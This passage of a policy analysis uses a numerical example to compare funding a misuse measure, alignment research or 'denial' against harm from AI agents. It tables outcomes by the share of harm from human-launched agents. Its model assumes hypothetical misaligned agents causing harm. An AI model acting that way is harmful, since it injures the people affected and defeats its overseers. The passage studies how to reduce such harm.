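The last column of the table covers the possibility that alignment makes agents more useful to criminals, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, and so raises the harm from human-launched agents by 10%. Alignment would then remove only 50 × (1 − *s*) − 10 × *s* = 50 − 60 × *s*.

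| Human-launched share (*s*) | Misuse measure | Alignment | Denial | Alignment with side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 30 | 8 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 2 |

Without the side effect, alignment is best when *s* is below 40%, denial is best between 40% and 60%, and the misuse measure is best above 60%. With the side effect, alignment is best only when *s* is below one third, and denial is best between one third and 60%.

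The range depends heavily on how well denial works. If denial removes a share *d* of all harm, it is the best choice when *s* lies between 1 − 2*d* and 2*d*. That range would be 20% to 80% if denial were 40% effective, but at 25% or less denial would never beat both alternatives.

Denial is also the safer choice for a funder who doesn't know *s*. At worst, when all the harm comes from one origin, denial removes 20 units less than the best option. The misuse measure can fall short of the best option by 50 units, because it removes nothing when all the harm comes from misalignment.

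The share refers to harm, not to the number of agents. Suppose people launch 95 agents that each cause one unit of harm, and five misaligned agents each cause 19 units. People launched 95% of the agents, but each origin accounts for half the harm. Ånestrand's forecast that people will launch most early agents would therefore not be enough to choose a measure.

The example leaves out interactions between measures. If the funder can afford two, and denial removes 30% of whatever harm the other measure leaves, the misuse measure and denial together remove 30 + 35 × *s* units. The misuse measure and alignment together always remove 50 units, ignoring the side effect. When *s* is 50%, denial is the best single choice, but combining it with the misuse measure removes only 47.5 units, fewer than the misuse measure and alignment remove. Denial belongs in the best pair only when *s* is below about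 43% or above about 57%.

It also leaves out diminishing returns and tractability, meaning how readily money turns into progress. The first million dollars spent on identity checks might stop careless criminals, while the next million might achieve much less against skilled ones. Alignment research might take years to reduce any harm, or a cheap discovery might reduce a great deal. A real funder would have to estimate what the next dollar would achieve for each measure, and the 50% and 30% used here are not estimates of that.
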